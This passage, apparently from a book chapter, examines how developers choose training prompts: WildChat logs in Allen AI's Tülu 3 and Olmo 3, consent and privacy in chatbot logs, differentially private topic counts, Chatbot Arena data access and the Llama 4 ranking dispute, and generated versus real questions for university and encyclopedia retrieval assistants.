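Researchers outside the large companies had no such logs, so some of them offered free chatbots in exchange for data. *WildChat* (2024) describes two such chatbots, which ran OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4. Anyone could use them without an account after agreeing to a data-sharing notice and confirming that agreement. The first release of the dataset contained about a million conversations, and the latest, *WildChat-4.8M-Full*, contains 4.7 million from before August 2025.

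The Allen Institute for AI, which hosted these chatbots, has used the logs to train its own open models. Tülu 3 is its published recipe for turning a model that continues text into an assistant. Its developers started from 23.3 million candidate prompts from more than 20 sources and kept 939,344 of them, about 4%, according to *Fixing It in Post* (2025). WildChat was one of the sources for general conversation. *Tulu 3* (2024) explains that they used so many sources because varied training data make a model more robust to uncommon inputs.

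In the institute's later Olmo 3 models, logged questions are a minority. In the stage where the model imitates good answers, the Olmo 3 training mix reproduced in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) has 302,406 WildChat examples out of about 2.1 million, or 14%. For the smaller model in the version that reasons at length before answering, *Olmo 3* (2025) lists 83,054 out of about 2.27 million, or 3.7%. In that mix, three safety collections make up 4.0%, and one collection of mathematics problems, with many prompts repeated up to 16 times, makes up a third. No plausible group of users asks mathematics questions a third of the time. The developers chose π to build skills, and logged questions were one source among several.

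To test what that ingredient adds, they trained a model on 100,000 reasoning examples, then trained others on the same examples plus up to 100,000 from one further source. Adding WildChat and OpenAssistant, another collection of conversations, raised the average score on nine tests from 39.2 to 44.2. The score on AlpacaEval, which compares answers to open-ended requests, rose from 19.0 to 38.5, the largest gain from any source. On one of the two coding tests, the score fell from 35.4 to 28.7. Prompts that a model had written for invented characters raised the overall average more, to 45.9, but raised the AlpacaEval score less. These results fit the idea that logged questions help most on tests that resemble real conversation, although every added source also meant more training data.

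Logs from one product can also contain requests that don't suit another. The Olmo 3 team sorted WildChat prompts by topic, using categories that OpenAI researchers had published for ChatGPT, and then cut back on bare greetings and on requests to generate images, which Olmo can't do. The team reports that the model behaved better afterward, but judged this with an informal set of questions.

The answers in a log matter too, and developers often replace them. The Olmo 3 team trained its reasoning model on WildChat questions but had another model, DeepSeek R1, write new answers. Feuer and Hegde (2025), in *WILDCHAT-50M*, collected answers to WildChat prompts from more than 50 models and used them to build a training mix that beat Tülu 3's with 40% as many examples. The two mixes differed in both questions and answers, so it's unclear how much the questions contributed to the gain.

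### Consent and privacy at the large companies

Companies with popular chatbots can now draw on far larger logs. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read 28 policy documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI for *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, and concluded that all six companies appear to train on consumers' chats by default. For Amazon, whose written policies didn't mention training, they relied on a notice in the chatbot. Barrett's *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images* (September 2026) still described training by default as the norm among major chatbots.

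Until September 2025, Anthropic trained on users' chats with its Claude models only if they had switched the setting on. It now does so unless they switch it off (Wheeler 2025, *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*). It keeps the chats of users who allow training for five years and those of other users for 30 days (Anthropic, *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*). OpenAI also trains on ChatGPT conversations unless the user opts out (OpenAI, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, March 2026).

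The default affects the quality of both the logs and the consent. If users have to opt in, the logs come from volunteers, who may be unusual. If they have to opt out, the logs include everyone who never looked at the setting, which gives a better estimate of λ but means that many people contribute without having decided to. King and colleagues object to this lack of active consent, partly because a conversation can reveal more than a form. For example, someone asking for medical advice may disclose both an illness and how they caught it.

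Some kinds of use stay out of the logs regardless of what individual users choose. Anthropic's terms for training on chats don't cover its API or its services for businesses, governments and schools, and King and colleagues found that companies typically exclude business customers. OpenAI likewise trained InstructGPT without data from its customers' finished products. This gap is serious for high-stakes questions, because a hospital or law firm that uses a chatbot probably has a business contract. Microsoft also doesn't train on chats from signed-in users under 18, and OpenAI doesn't train on temporary chats, which people may well choose for their most private questions.

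Public logs also carry a privacy risk. WildChat's creators used software to remove personal details and replaced each user's IP address with a code. But *WildFeedback* (2024) notes that these codes, together with the published browser details, could still let someone link conversations from the same person. According to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026), researchers also found personal information that the software had missed, and WildChat's creators took steps to remove it.

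### What logs leave out

Logs describe a product's users, and these can be an odd group. For most of the InstructGPT project, OpenAI admitted API users from a waitlist that had started with its own employees. WildChat's users are unusual in a different way. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026), in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, compared them with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot in 2024. The table shows the percentage of conversations on each subject:

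| Subject | Copilot users active 1–10 days | Copilot users active 26 days or more | WildChat users active 1–10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Creative writing | 3.5 | 6.4 | 21.6 |
| Programming | 5.1 | 8.9 | 14.5 |
| Entertainment | 4.8 | 4.1 | 2.8 |
| Travel | 3.2 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| Shopping | 1.7 | 0.9 | 0.6 |

Even WildChat's occasional users resembled Copilot's most active ones. *AI Fiction in the Wild* suggests that a free service without accounts may attract people with lower incomes, people in countries that ban ChatGPT, and people who want to test a model's limits. WildChat also received prompts from software. Many of its later prompts are copies of one template with different text filled in, for jobs like translation, and Hicke and Tomlinson discarded everything from September 2024 on to avoid most of them. *WildVis* (2024) found a cluster of prompts for the image generator Midjourney in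 WildChat and a cluster about chemistry in LMSYS-Chat-1M, another large public collection.

A developer who knows about such a skew can partly correct it with importance weighting. To match WildChat's mixture to that of Copilot's occasional users, travel conversations would need a weight of 3.2 / 0.6, or about 5, and creative writing a weight of about 0.16. But this requires a second log for comparison, and WildChat has hardly any examples of some kinds of question. For example, its users almost never asked for help finding a website, while users did so in 5.3% of Copilot conversations at the start of the study.

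Logs also omit questions that people have learned not to ask. Estimating demand from GPT-3's logs, for example, would have suggested that customers had little interest in giving plain instructions, when the more likely explanation is that GPT-3 was bad at following them. Hicke and Tomlinson found that the number of different tasks and subjects people used Copilot for fell by 10% to 30% between the first and last quarters of their time with it. Some of these users may have given up on tasks that Copilot did badly and others may have settled on what they needed, but the logs don't show which users did which.

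Filters then remove some of the questions people asked. Ouyang and colleagues report dropping training prompts that contained personal information, while OpenAI's announcement describes annotators deleting the information from the prompts. The difference matters for medicine and law, where people tend to include personal details because the answer depends on them. Contractors could also skip prompts whose purpose was very unclear, and generally skipped evaluations that needed expertise they lacked. Skipping probably removed difficult professional questions more often than requests for a poem.

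Safety filters have a similar effect. WildChat's creators removed about 61,000 conversations that OpenAI's moderation software had flagged as sexual content involving minors, and they recommend a smaller version without toxic conversations for most purposes. There are good reasons for both decisions, but a person describing abuse to get help may use many of the same words as an abuser. A developer who trains only on the filtered logs may therefore have few examples of how people ask for that help.

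### Using topic counts instead of chats

A developer can learn from logs without training on anyone's chats. Software sorts the logged questions into topics, and the developer keeps only the number of questions in each. A model then generates questions on every topic, and the developer samples them in the same proportions as in the logs. OpenAI's contractors did something similar by hand when they wrote prompts from vague summaries of applications for API access.

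Even counts can expose people if a topic is rare enough. One protection is to publish only figures that cover many users, as Hicke and Tomlinson did with a minimum of 200. Another is differential privacy, which adds random noise so that the published counts would look almost the same if any one person's data were missing. A standard version replaces the count $n_k$ for topic k with

$$\tilde n_k=n_k+\text{Laplace}\!\left(\frac{c}{\varepsilon}\right),$$

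where Laplace noise is a random number centered on zero, c is the largest number of questions that the count includes from any one person, and ε sets the strength of the protection, with smaller values giving more. The noise has a typical size of $\sqrt2\,c/\varepsilon$.

Suppose ε = 1 and the log has a million questions, 100,000 of them about cooking and 100 about drug overdoses. If each person contributes one question, the noise is about 1.4 and both counts stay accurate. If each person can contribute 200, as in InstructGPT's logs, the noise is about 283. The cooking count is still accurate to within about 0.3%, but the overdose count could easily come out as 300 or as less than zero. A tight cap on each person's questions therefore limits the influence of heavy users and also lets the statistics measure rarer topics. A minimum group size of 200 users would hide the overdose questions.

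*Privacy-Preserving Instructions for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) tested artificial instructions that were generated under differential privacy and then resampled to bring their mixture closer to that of real ones. Resampling raised a 7-billion-parameter model's win rate against a baseline by a relative 8.6%, compared with training on the same kind of instructions without resampling. In training from human feedback, the method behind InstructGPT's last two stages, artificial instructions worked about as well as real ones for a 1.3-billion-parameter model. These results are encouraging for average quality, but they are overall scores for small models and don't settle whether the approach preserves answers to rare questions.

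If businesses, teenagers and discouraged users are missing from the logs, they are also missing from the topic counts, and a topic that nobody raised gets no generated questions. A developer who generates questions from a topic list can fill these gaps more easily than one who trains on the chats themselves, because a generator can produce questions for any topic on the list. For example, the developer can add overdoses with a coverage floor of 1% in one line, whatever their noisy count, though the wording of the questions would still be a guess.

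## Tuning to one platform's questions: Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena is a public website where visitors ask language models questions and vote on the answers. AI companies advertise their models' places in the resulting ranking. They also receive many of the visitors' questions, so a developer can train on last month's questions and face similar ones next month. The Arena is therefore a good place to see what a developer gains by moving π toward one particular λ, and whether the gain extends beyond the Arena.

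### How the ranking works

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any prompt, and two models answer it side by side as "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation and then votes for A, B, a tie or "both are bad" (*AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, 2026). The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote. Researchers from UC Berkeley and other universities launched the site in 2023. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports over 240,000 votes after several months, and by spring 2025 the total had passed three million. The organization that runs the site renamed itself LMArena and is now called Arena.

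The ranking uses the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians also apply to sports. It gives each model i a score $R_i$ chosen so that the chance of model i beating model j fits the votes:

$$P(i\text{ beats }j)=\frac{1}{1+10^{(R_j-R_i)/400}}$$

A model that leads another by 100 points should win 64% of their contests.

Rare failures barely affect the ranking, as with any average. If one prompt in a thousand concerns a dangerous combination of drugs, a model with 3,000 votes has answered about three of them. Losing all three instead of winning them would lower its score by about 0.7 points, while random variation after 3,000 votes is about 6 points. Visitors also judge the answers themselves, and most can't check a drug interaction. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) argues that such rankings measure how persuasive answers are to typical users with typical questions, rather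 than how well a model does at long tasks with serious consequences.

### Who receives the questions

Each prompt goes to two models, and a company that serves its own models through an API sees every prompt they receive. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) used records of about two million contests to estimate how unevenly this spreads the data. It estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%, and that these two companies, Meta and Anthropic together received 62.8%. Eight of the paper's thirteen authors worked at Cohere, which enters its own models in the Arena.

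Stronger and newer models appear in contests more often. On the busiest days in the sample, a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of contests, while the highest figure for Reka, a startup, was 3.3%. Companies can also enter several unreleased versions of a model at once. Cohere's share of the prompts rose from 5.9% with one version to 19.4% with three. Developers whose models run on someone else's servers have to rely on public data or ask LMArena for a 20% sample of the contests that involved their models.

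LMArena replied that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to improve visitors' experience. It also disputed the 8.8% figure for the share of open models, which LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* puts at 40.9%. Most of this disagreement is about definitions. Singh and colleagues' figure, 8.9% in the later version of their paper, covers only models with fully open licenses. By their count, models that anyone can download under more restrictive terms make up another 29.7%, for a total of 38.6%.

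### How often the questions repeat

The Arena's λ differs from that of most products. Its visitors are disproportionately developers, who like puzzles and trick questions such as how many r's are in "strawberry". Prompts can't exceed 12,000 characters, which keeps out long contracts and medical records. Singh and colleagues cite a count of 33,000 Arena conversations that found dozens of questions mentioning *Star Trek* and none mentioning Chaucer.

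"The Leaderboard Illusion" measured repetition in 197,217 single-question conversations that the Arena sent to Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025. Removing duplicates shrank the collection by 20.1% on average, and by 26.5% in March. Of the December prompts, 7.3% came back word for word in January, or 9% counting near-identical wording. Cohere saw only a small part of the traffic, so a company with a bigger share would probably find more of next month's prompts in its logs.

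The mix of prompts changes considerably over longer periods. Russian prompts rose from 1% in April 2023 to 8.8% a year later. Chinese prompts reached 16.4% in March 2024, when LMArena introduced a separate Chinese ranking, and had fallen to 6.2% by January 2025. The public records that Singh and colleagues used end in August 2024. The later language figures are less reliable because they seem to come only from contests involving Cohere's models, several of which specialize in many languages. Still, a recent log is clearly more useful to a developer than an old one.

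### Training on Arena data

Singh and colleagues then tested how training on such data affects a model. They trained three copies of a Cohere model with 7 billion parameters, each for 1,300 steps of 128 examples, or about 166,000 examples, and varied only the mixture of data. One copy got no Arena data, one got 30% and one got 70%. The rest came from Cohere's own collection of instructions, multilingual tasks, mathematics and code.

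They scored the copies on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult English prompts that the Arena's researchers had selected from visitors' questions. OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each copy's answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and picked a winner. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

| Arena share of training data | Win rate on ArenaHard | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
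| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

The win rate more than doubled, which is the 112% relative gain reported in the paper. The mixture with 30% Arena data produced nearly three quarters of the improvement, so most of the benefit didn't require a training set made up mainly of Arena questions. MMLU accuracy didn't rise, and its dip at 30% may be chance, because Singh and colleagues trained each mixture only once.

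LMArena objected that the result is not evidence about the Arena itself, because ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts judged by a model, with no human votes. Singh and colleagues point out that ArenaHard scores have a 98.6% correlation with the Arena's human ranking. But that correlation comes from comparing models that different companies trained differently, and it may not hold for a model trained specifically on Arena data. If human voters agreed with GPT-4o, the improvement from 23.5% to 49.9% would mean a very large gain of about 205 points in the Arena's ranking. Entering the three copies in the Arena would have settled the question, and it was feasible, since Cohere did enter other experimental models.

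*The Leaderboard Illusion*, as presented at NeurIPS in 2025, still reports gains of up to 112% on ArenaHard, and Singh and colleagues' slides still described access to Arena data as a risk for overfitting. Overfitting means learning the peculiarities of the training data at the expense of performance elsewhere. The MMLU result is weak evidence of it, because accuracy hardly fell and because a model can become much better at writing emails or explaining code without learning any more history or chemistry. To show that the gain is confined to the Arena, the researchers would have needed to test the copies on real requests from somewhere else.

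### Choosing the version that voters like

A developer can also fit a model to the Arena without training on its questions, by entering many versions and releasing the one that voters prefer. Singh and colleagues asked anonymous models in the Arena who had made them, and found 27 unreleased versions from Meta and 10 from Google between January and March 2025. If N versions have true scores that vary with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{true}}$, and voting adds random error with standard deviation $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$, they estimate that the best-scoring version will beat the average by roughly

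$$\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{true}}^2+\sigma_{\text{noise}}^2}\;\sqrt{2\ln N}.$$

With 3,000 votes per version, $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ is about 6.3 points. The top scorer among fifty identical versions would then land about 18 points above its true score by chance. LMArena's simulation of this case gives about 11 points. If the versions' true scores differ, with $\sigma_{\text{true}}=20$, the formula gives a gain of between 55 and 60 points.

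The dispute about these numbers began with an earlier simulation. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that it showed a gain of about 100 points from ten versions. *Feedback on Figure 7*, the platform's technical reply, objected that the simulation skipped the Bradley-Terry model and that the result depended entirely on the amount of variation assumed. The later version of the paper simulates votes with the Bradley-Terry model and reports a gain of about 50 points from twenty versions, although one of its summary boxes still has the old figure.

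The two sides are now fairly close on the mathematics. LMArena argues that the lucky part of the gain fades as new votes come in. This follows from the formula, since $\sigma_{\text{noise}}$ shrinks toward zero. The part due to real differences between versions remains. Singh and colleagues consider that part a distortion, while LMArena says benchmarks exist to help developers find their best model. Whether it is a distortion depends on λ. The winning version is the best one for the Arena's visitors and their questions, but a hospital or a bank might have been better off with one of the versions that Meta or Google discarded.

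### The two versions of Llama 4

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, which appeared in second place on the Arena with a score of 1417. Meta's announcement attributed the score to an "experimental chat version", though the software blogger Simon Willison, in *Initial impressions of Llama 4*, at first took it for the released model's. LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests and said, in a statement quoted by Willison (2025), that Meta should have made it clearer that it had customized the model for human preference. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), that version's answers in the contests were consistently longer, with more formatting and many emoticons.

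When LMArena added the downloadable version of Maverick, it ranked about 32nd, according to Tech Edition's *Meta's plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, later said that tuning a version to reach the top had been "relatively easy" and that the released model had no such tuning. In the same remarks, which Willison also quotes, he said the Arena's questions were skewed toward uses that ordinary people don't have for Meta's products. Zuckerberg had an obvious reason to play down a poor ranking, but if his description of the questions is right, Meta advertised its score on one λ while building its product for another.

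LMArena responded by promising to update its policies, and it decided to rank only the unmodified Maverick. After the paper by Singh and colleagues, it announced plans to state explicitly that every developer may test several versions before release, and to mark retired models. It planned to mark them because Singh and colleagues had found 205 models that had nearly stopped appearing, while LMArena listed only 47 as retired. If a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, the released model's score would be provisional until the model received 2,000 new votes. These plans were still described as preliminary in August 2026 in the copy of the reply on the platform's newer site, Arena, but companies seldom edit old announcements, so the plans may have changed.

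The provisional label would deal with lucky scores, but it would not limit how many versions a company can test or reveal the scores of the versions it dropped. Singh and colleagues had asked for both, suggesting a limit of three versions at a time. In *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, Willison wanted at least a footnote for each top model listing how many versions its maker had tried and how they scored.

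### Three explanations for the gain

A model that scores higher after training on Arena data may have become better at answering requests that people make everywhere. It may instead have learned the voters' taste in style, such as bulleted lists, a certain length and a cheerful tone. Or it may have memorized prompts that keep coming back. All three would leave MMLU accuracy about where it was, so that test can't tell them apart. Other tests could, because each explanation predicts a different pattern of results:

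| Source of the gain | Does it survive on Arena prompts unlike any in training? | Does it survive when all answers are rewritten in one plain format? | Does it survive on real questions from another product? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answers to common requests | Yes | Yes | Mostly |
| Voters' taste in style | Yes | No | Only if those users share the taste |
| Memorized prompts | No | Yes | No |

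Memorization probably explains the smallest part of the gain. If 9% of the test prompts had also appeared in training, a copy that went from losing all of them to winning all of them would raise its win rate by nine percentage points, but the actual gain was 26.4. That nine-point limit would be higher if ArenaHard overlapped more with the training data than one month's prompts do with the next's. Cohere could check this by counting the matches and scoring those prompts separately. Prompts written after the training data ended would make a cleaner test.

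Style probably matters more. The Llama 4 episode is consistent with that, but it doesn't isolate style, because the experimental version's answers may also have differed in substance from the released version's. Surge AI, which sells human evaluations, checked 500 Arena votes, disagreed with 52% of them and blamed voters for rewarding answers that only look competent. In one of its examples, the winning answer made up a detail about *The Wizard of Oz*. But Surge AI benefits if people distrust free votes, and two careful judges will often disagree on matters of preference anyway. Chiang and colleagues found in 2024 that visitors' votes agreed well with experts' votes. A fairer test would have experts judge the same answers twice, once as written and once with the formatting stripped and the length evened out.

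Some of the gain is probably real improvement. When the Olmo 3 team added logged conversations, mostly collected outside the Arena, to a model's training, its score on another test of open-ended requests roughly doubled. Cohere's copy without Arena data may have lacked practice at ordinary conversation. I would most like to see a fourth copy trained with 70% WildChat data. If it also reached a win rate near 50%, most of the gain would come from practice with real requests in general, whereas a rate still near 25% would mean the gain was specific to the Arena.

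People's choices outside the Arena offer another check. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy suggested looking at OpenRouter, a service that lets companies switch easily between models, because its customers have real tasks and pay for the answers. In late April 2025, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had been the most used model there over the previous month, but it stood 20th in the Arena, according to Willison. Usage is also a biased measure, because it reflects price as well as quality and counts text processed rather than people. Willison also warns that one large customer switching models could change the order.

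## Generated questions for document assistants: a university and an encyclopedia

Companies whose models compete in the Arena can study the questions that visitors asked last month, but an organization launching an assistant for its own documents usually has no such record. For example, a university building a chatbot to answer questions from its web pages may not have any questions from students yet. Its developers can have a language model generate questions from those pages.

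In a typical document assistant, a search program called the retriever looks through the documents for passages relevant to the question, and a language model then writes an answer from those passages. Researchers call this retrieval-augmented generation. Developers use generated questions to train retrievers and to compare them before launch.

### How a document becomes a question

Tamber, Kazi and colleagues (2025), in *Conventional Contrastive Learning Often Falls Short*, describe a typical procedure:

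1. They drew up to 100,000 passages at random from the collection that the retriever would search.
2. They gave each passage to Llama 3.1, an open model with 8 billion parameters, and asked for a query of under 20 words to which the passage was relevant. They did this for six kinds of query, including questions, claims, titles and strings of keywords, and usually put a few examples in the prompt.
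3. They searched the collection with each generated query and dropped the query if its own passage wasn't among the top 20 results. A slower and more accurate model then reordered those 20, and they kept the query only if its own passage came first.

The surviving pairs of query and passage teach the retriever to put the right passage near the top.

This procedure produces evenly spread questions because random sampling gives each document a share of the questions that depends on its length, not on how many people need it. The questions have answers because the model writes each one from a passage that contains the answer. They tend to be long because the model takes details and vocabulary from the passage, while a student who types "Timetable?" to find out when classes start has no such passage to draw on.

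Strict filtering probably adds to the effect, because a vague query matches many passages about equally well and its own passage may not rank first. When Tamber and colleagues applied the same filter to queries that people had typed into the Bing search engine, it removed many of them, leaving about 56,000, compared with 96,000 to 98,000 generated ones. They suggest this was also because the passages paired with the human queries were often not the best matches.

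### A university chatbot

*Beyond Benchmark Scores*, by Filip Kucia and Barbara Gawlik, measures the gap between generated and real questions for MiNIonek, a chatbot at the mathematics faculty of Warsaw University of Technology. Kucia and Gawlik generated 1,851 questions from the faculty's web pages and PDF files with the default settings of Google's NotebookLM. Before the chatbot launched, they also asked students for questions the students had recently needed answered. After removing duplicates, they had 322 questions from 89 students.

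| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 15.7 | 6.8 |
| Source pages | 165 | 53 |
| Share about the three most used pages | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Share about the academic calendar | 0% | 7.5% |
| Share about internships | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Share about thesis procedures | 6.3% | 1.2% |
| Share with no single static source page | 0% | 49% |

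Of the 157 student questions in the last row, some depended on the student's own circumstances or on live information that the documents lacked, and others were too ambiguous to assign to one page. The figures for source pages therefore cover only the other 165 student questions, a quarter of which concerned one page, the university's academic calendar.

Kucia and Gawlik then tested three search setups on both sets. All three used embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a model computes for each text so that texts with similar meanings get similar numbers. One also matched keywords. The table shows how often each setup returned the right page among its top five results. It also shows the score for always returning the five most requested pages, whatever the question.

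| Search method | Generated questions | Students' questions | Seconds per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings, ChromaDB software | 0.820 | 0.527 | 0.33 |
| Embeddings, Qdrant software | 0.849 | 0.545 | 1.57 |
| Embeddings and keywords, Qdrant software | 0.896 | 0.527 | 2.70 |
| Always the five most requested pages | 0.233 | 0.545 | – |

The success rate fell from 0.82–0.90 on generated questions to 0.53–0.55 on students' questions. The larger number of generated questions doesn't explain the drop, because the keyword setup never scored below 0.824 when Kucia and Gawlik drew 1,000 random samples of 165 generated questions. The different topics don't explain all of it either, because the rate also fell within six of the seven largest topics that both sets shared. The exception was class schedules, where students' broad keywords easily matched the main schedule page.

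On students' questions, no search method beat the fixed list of five pages. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the search methods, because the list relies on knowing which pages the students would ask about. The list also fails on every question about the other 48 pages, while a search method with an equal score can succeed on some of those and miss a few about the popular pages. The overall success rate doesn't distinguish the two, so developers also need a separate score for the less popular pages.

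Kucia and Gawlik conclude that a generated test can choose the wrong system, since the keyword setup came first on generated questions but not on students' questions. It trailed on the students' questions by 0.527 to 0.545, a gap of three questions out of 165 that could easily be chance. Their data do support the more modest conclusion that the keyword setup's lead disappeared on students' questions, even though it took eight times as long per question as the fastest setup.

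The study has other limits. Each student gave an average of three to four questions, so one person's habits can count several times. Kucia and Gawlik acknowledge that people may write more tersely in a survey than to a chatbot, and that they tried only one way of generating questions. Most importantly for the choice of π, they compared search methods but did not train any. They found that a generated test overstated how well search would work for students, but a retriever trained on the generated questions might still have worked well for them.

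### The Danish encyclopedia

In *The Coverage Illusion*, Hussain and Nielbo (2026) used query logs, rather than a survey, to study an assistant that answers from the roughly 240,000 articles of the Danish National Encyclopedia. They compared 1,000 logged queries with three sets of 1,000 generated ones. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the first set from the articles, with real queries in the prompt as examples of style. An older model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, then rewrote every query as a string of keywords and, separately, as a conversational question.

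They ran five search methods on each set. Three search the encyclopedia directly, including a hybrid method that combines keywords with embeddings. The other two use a language model before searching. In one of these, HyDE, the model writes an imaginary answer to the question, and the system looks for passages that resemble it. HyDE took about 96 seconds per query, including the final answer, compared with 37 for hybrid search. If a search finds nothing, the assistant declines to answer.

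Hussain and Nielbo report that the generated queries implied a need for a language model's help in over 90% of cases, while only 27.8% of real queries needed it. These figures measure different things. The 27.8% is the share of real queries for which hybrid search found no documents, while the figure of over 90% seems to be based on how often the methods with a language model found documents for generated queries, which was 93% to 95% of the time. Hybrid search found documents for 72% of the real queries and for 62% to 79% of the queries in each generated set. By the measure used for real queries, the generated sets therefore needed help about 21% to 38% of the time, a range that includes the real queries' 27.8%.

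A difference remains when the measure is the same for every set. Hussain and Nielbo had another model score each answer from 1 to 5 and selected the queries whose scores changed substantially with the search method. The last row of the table shows how often a method that used a language model was best for these queries.

| | Real queries | Generated, as written | Rewritten as keywords | Rewritten as conversation |
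|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average length in words | 7.0 | 21.5 | 6.5 | 14.4 |
| Single words | 8.8% | 0.0% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| 16 words or more | 6.6% | 67.7% | 0.5% | 39.4% |
| Well-formed sentences | 21.0% | 65.3% | 38.1% | 97.5% |
| Language model helped most | 52.4% | 78.4% | 71.6% | 63.3% |

The keyword rewrites are almost exactly as long as real queries, yet they gave a more misleading picture than the conversational ones, which are twice as long. On the keyword set, HyDE found documents for 32.9 percentage points more queries than hybrid search did, compared with 14.2 points on real queries. The keyword rewrites didn't reproduce what people were looking for. A typical real query, such as "human anatomy", names a topic that probably has its own article, whereas a rewrite such as "impressionism French painting 19th-century style" is still a detailed question about part of an article, with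 the grammar removed.

Hussain and Nielbo tested a cascade that tries hybrid search first and uses a language model only when hybrid search finds nothing. On real queries, the cascade scored 4.08 and took about a third less time than using HyDE every time, which scored 3.94. On the keyword rewrites, using HyDE every time scored 0.14 higher than the cascade. A developer who relied on the keyword rewrites would have chosen the slower system, which scored lower on real queries.

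They also trained small models to predict from a query's wording which search method would work best. Nearly three quarters of the training queries were generated. The best model sent over 90% of 5,000 new real queries to HyDE, far more than necessary. Training on real queries alone helped only a little, since the model still sent just 13.4% of queries to the methods that don't use a language model. The mismatch between π and λ was therefore only part of the problem. Hussain and Nielbo argue that one can't tell from a query's wording whether the encyclopedia has a matching article, and the cascade avoids this problem by searching first.

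The results come from one Danish reference work whose users mostly look up topics, and people who write longer questions might gain more from a language model's help. The 72% for hybrid search counts any document it found, even an irrelevant one, and falls to 57% if only documents that the judging model rated highly relevant count. The only models trained in the study were those that chose between search methods. Like the university study, it therefore provides evidence about choosing a system but very little about how training on generated questions would affect a model's answers.

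### What a generated test can compare

In *Towards Understanding Bias in Synthetic Data for Evaluation*, Rahmani, Ramineni and colleagues (2025) measured bias in synthetic test collections, where a model has written the test queries or judged which documents are relevant to them. They used 82 queries from a search competition, 51 written by people and the rest generated by two language models, GPT-4 and T5. The competing search systems tended to score higher on the generated queries. They also scored about 0.2 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, when GPT-4 judged the results than when people did. GPT-4's judgments gave a small further advantage to systems that used GPT models, although this was clear with only one of two scoring methods.

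The systems' ranking changed less than their scores. Rahmani and colleagues therefore consider synthetic collections more trustworthy for comparing systems than for estimating how well any one system works. Because there were only 31 generated queries, they ask for larger tests before anyone relies on this finding.

How reliably generated questions compare systems may depend on what differs between the systems. In experiments on four datasets, van Elburg, van der Putten and Marx (2025), in *Can we Evaluate RAGs with Synthetic Data?*, found that generated questions ranked retriever settings in much the same order as human-labeled questions did, but didn't reliably rank the language models that write the answers. A possible reason is that the test favors models whose style resembles that of the model that wrote the questions and reference answers. The Danish results suggest that comparisons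 of retrievers can also fail when real queries differ enough from generated ones.

### Training on generated questions

Training a model on questions that differ from real ones can improve its performance on real questions, even though testing it on such questions gives misleading results. The theory of mismatched training gives reasons to expect this improvement when the training budget is large enough, and several recent experiments with generated questions support it, with exceptions.

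Feng, Nishida and colleagues (2026), in *The Wisdom of Many Queries*, trained a retriever on 80,000 web documents. One version learned from one human-written query per document, and another from three queries per document that they asked a language model to make as varied as possible. They scored each version from 0 to 100 by how high it ranked the relevant documents. On real web searches like those in the human-written training set, the version trained on human queries scored 57.5 and the version trained on generated queries scored 53.3. On multi-hop questions, the version trained on generated queries led by 55.2 to 50.4. About half of that lead remained with only one generated query per document, so part of it came from having more queries.

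More variety didn't help on every test. In a smaller experiment with 8,000 documents, Feng and colleagues raised the number of varied queries per document from 1 to 20. The score on questions about long novels rose from 50.7 to 64.4, but the score on multi-hop questions from Wikipedia fell from 68.3 to 58.0. They argue that variety helps when questions are complex, which they measure by counting the distinct meaningful words in a question. The correlation is strong, but each estimate uses only four sets of questions, which also differ in other ways, such as document length.

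Tamber and colleagues found a smaller difference between human and generated queries. Training on 56,000 generated queries worked about as well as training on 56,000 human ones when tested on one year's set of real web searches, and scored about three points worse on another year's. Training on all six kinds of generated query gave the best score on five of six tests, but the advantage came from the number of queries rather than their variety. When they cut the mixture down to the size of a single kind, it did slightly worse on all six tests than queries that imitated ordinary web searches. Matching the kind of query to the test didn't always give the best score. On a test made up of scientific claims, training on generated claims scored 74.7, and training on imitated web searches scored 75.5.

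Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues (2026) changed how hard the generated questions are. In *Autodata*, they gave a language model computer science papers and asked it for research questions, each with a list of criteria for grading the answers. With ordinary prompting, the questions were too easy to be useful. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 0.68 on them, almost as high as a model a hundred times its size.

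They therefore built a loop in which the model wrote a question and the small and the large model each tried it three times. A question was accepted only if the large model averaged at least 0.65, the small one stayed below 0.5, and the gap between them was at least 0.2. Otherwise the question-writing model received feedback on what had gone wrong and tried again. An accepted question took 6.6 rounds on average. First attempts were often broad questions about a paper's main idea, and later ones were about particular steps of an algorithm or particular results.

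Kulikov and colleagues then trained copies of the small model on 1,300 questions of each type and tested them on 100 held-out questions of each type.

| Training questions | Test with easier questions | Test with harder questions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.630 | 0.366 |
| Ordinary prompting | 0.727 | 0.500 |
| From the loop | 0.774 | 0.632 |

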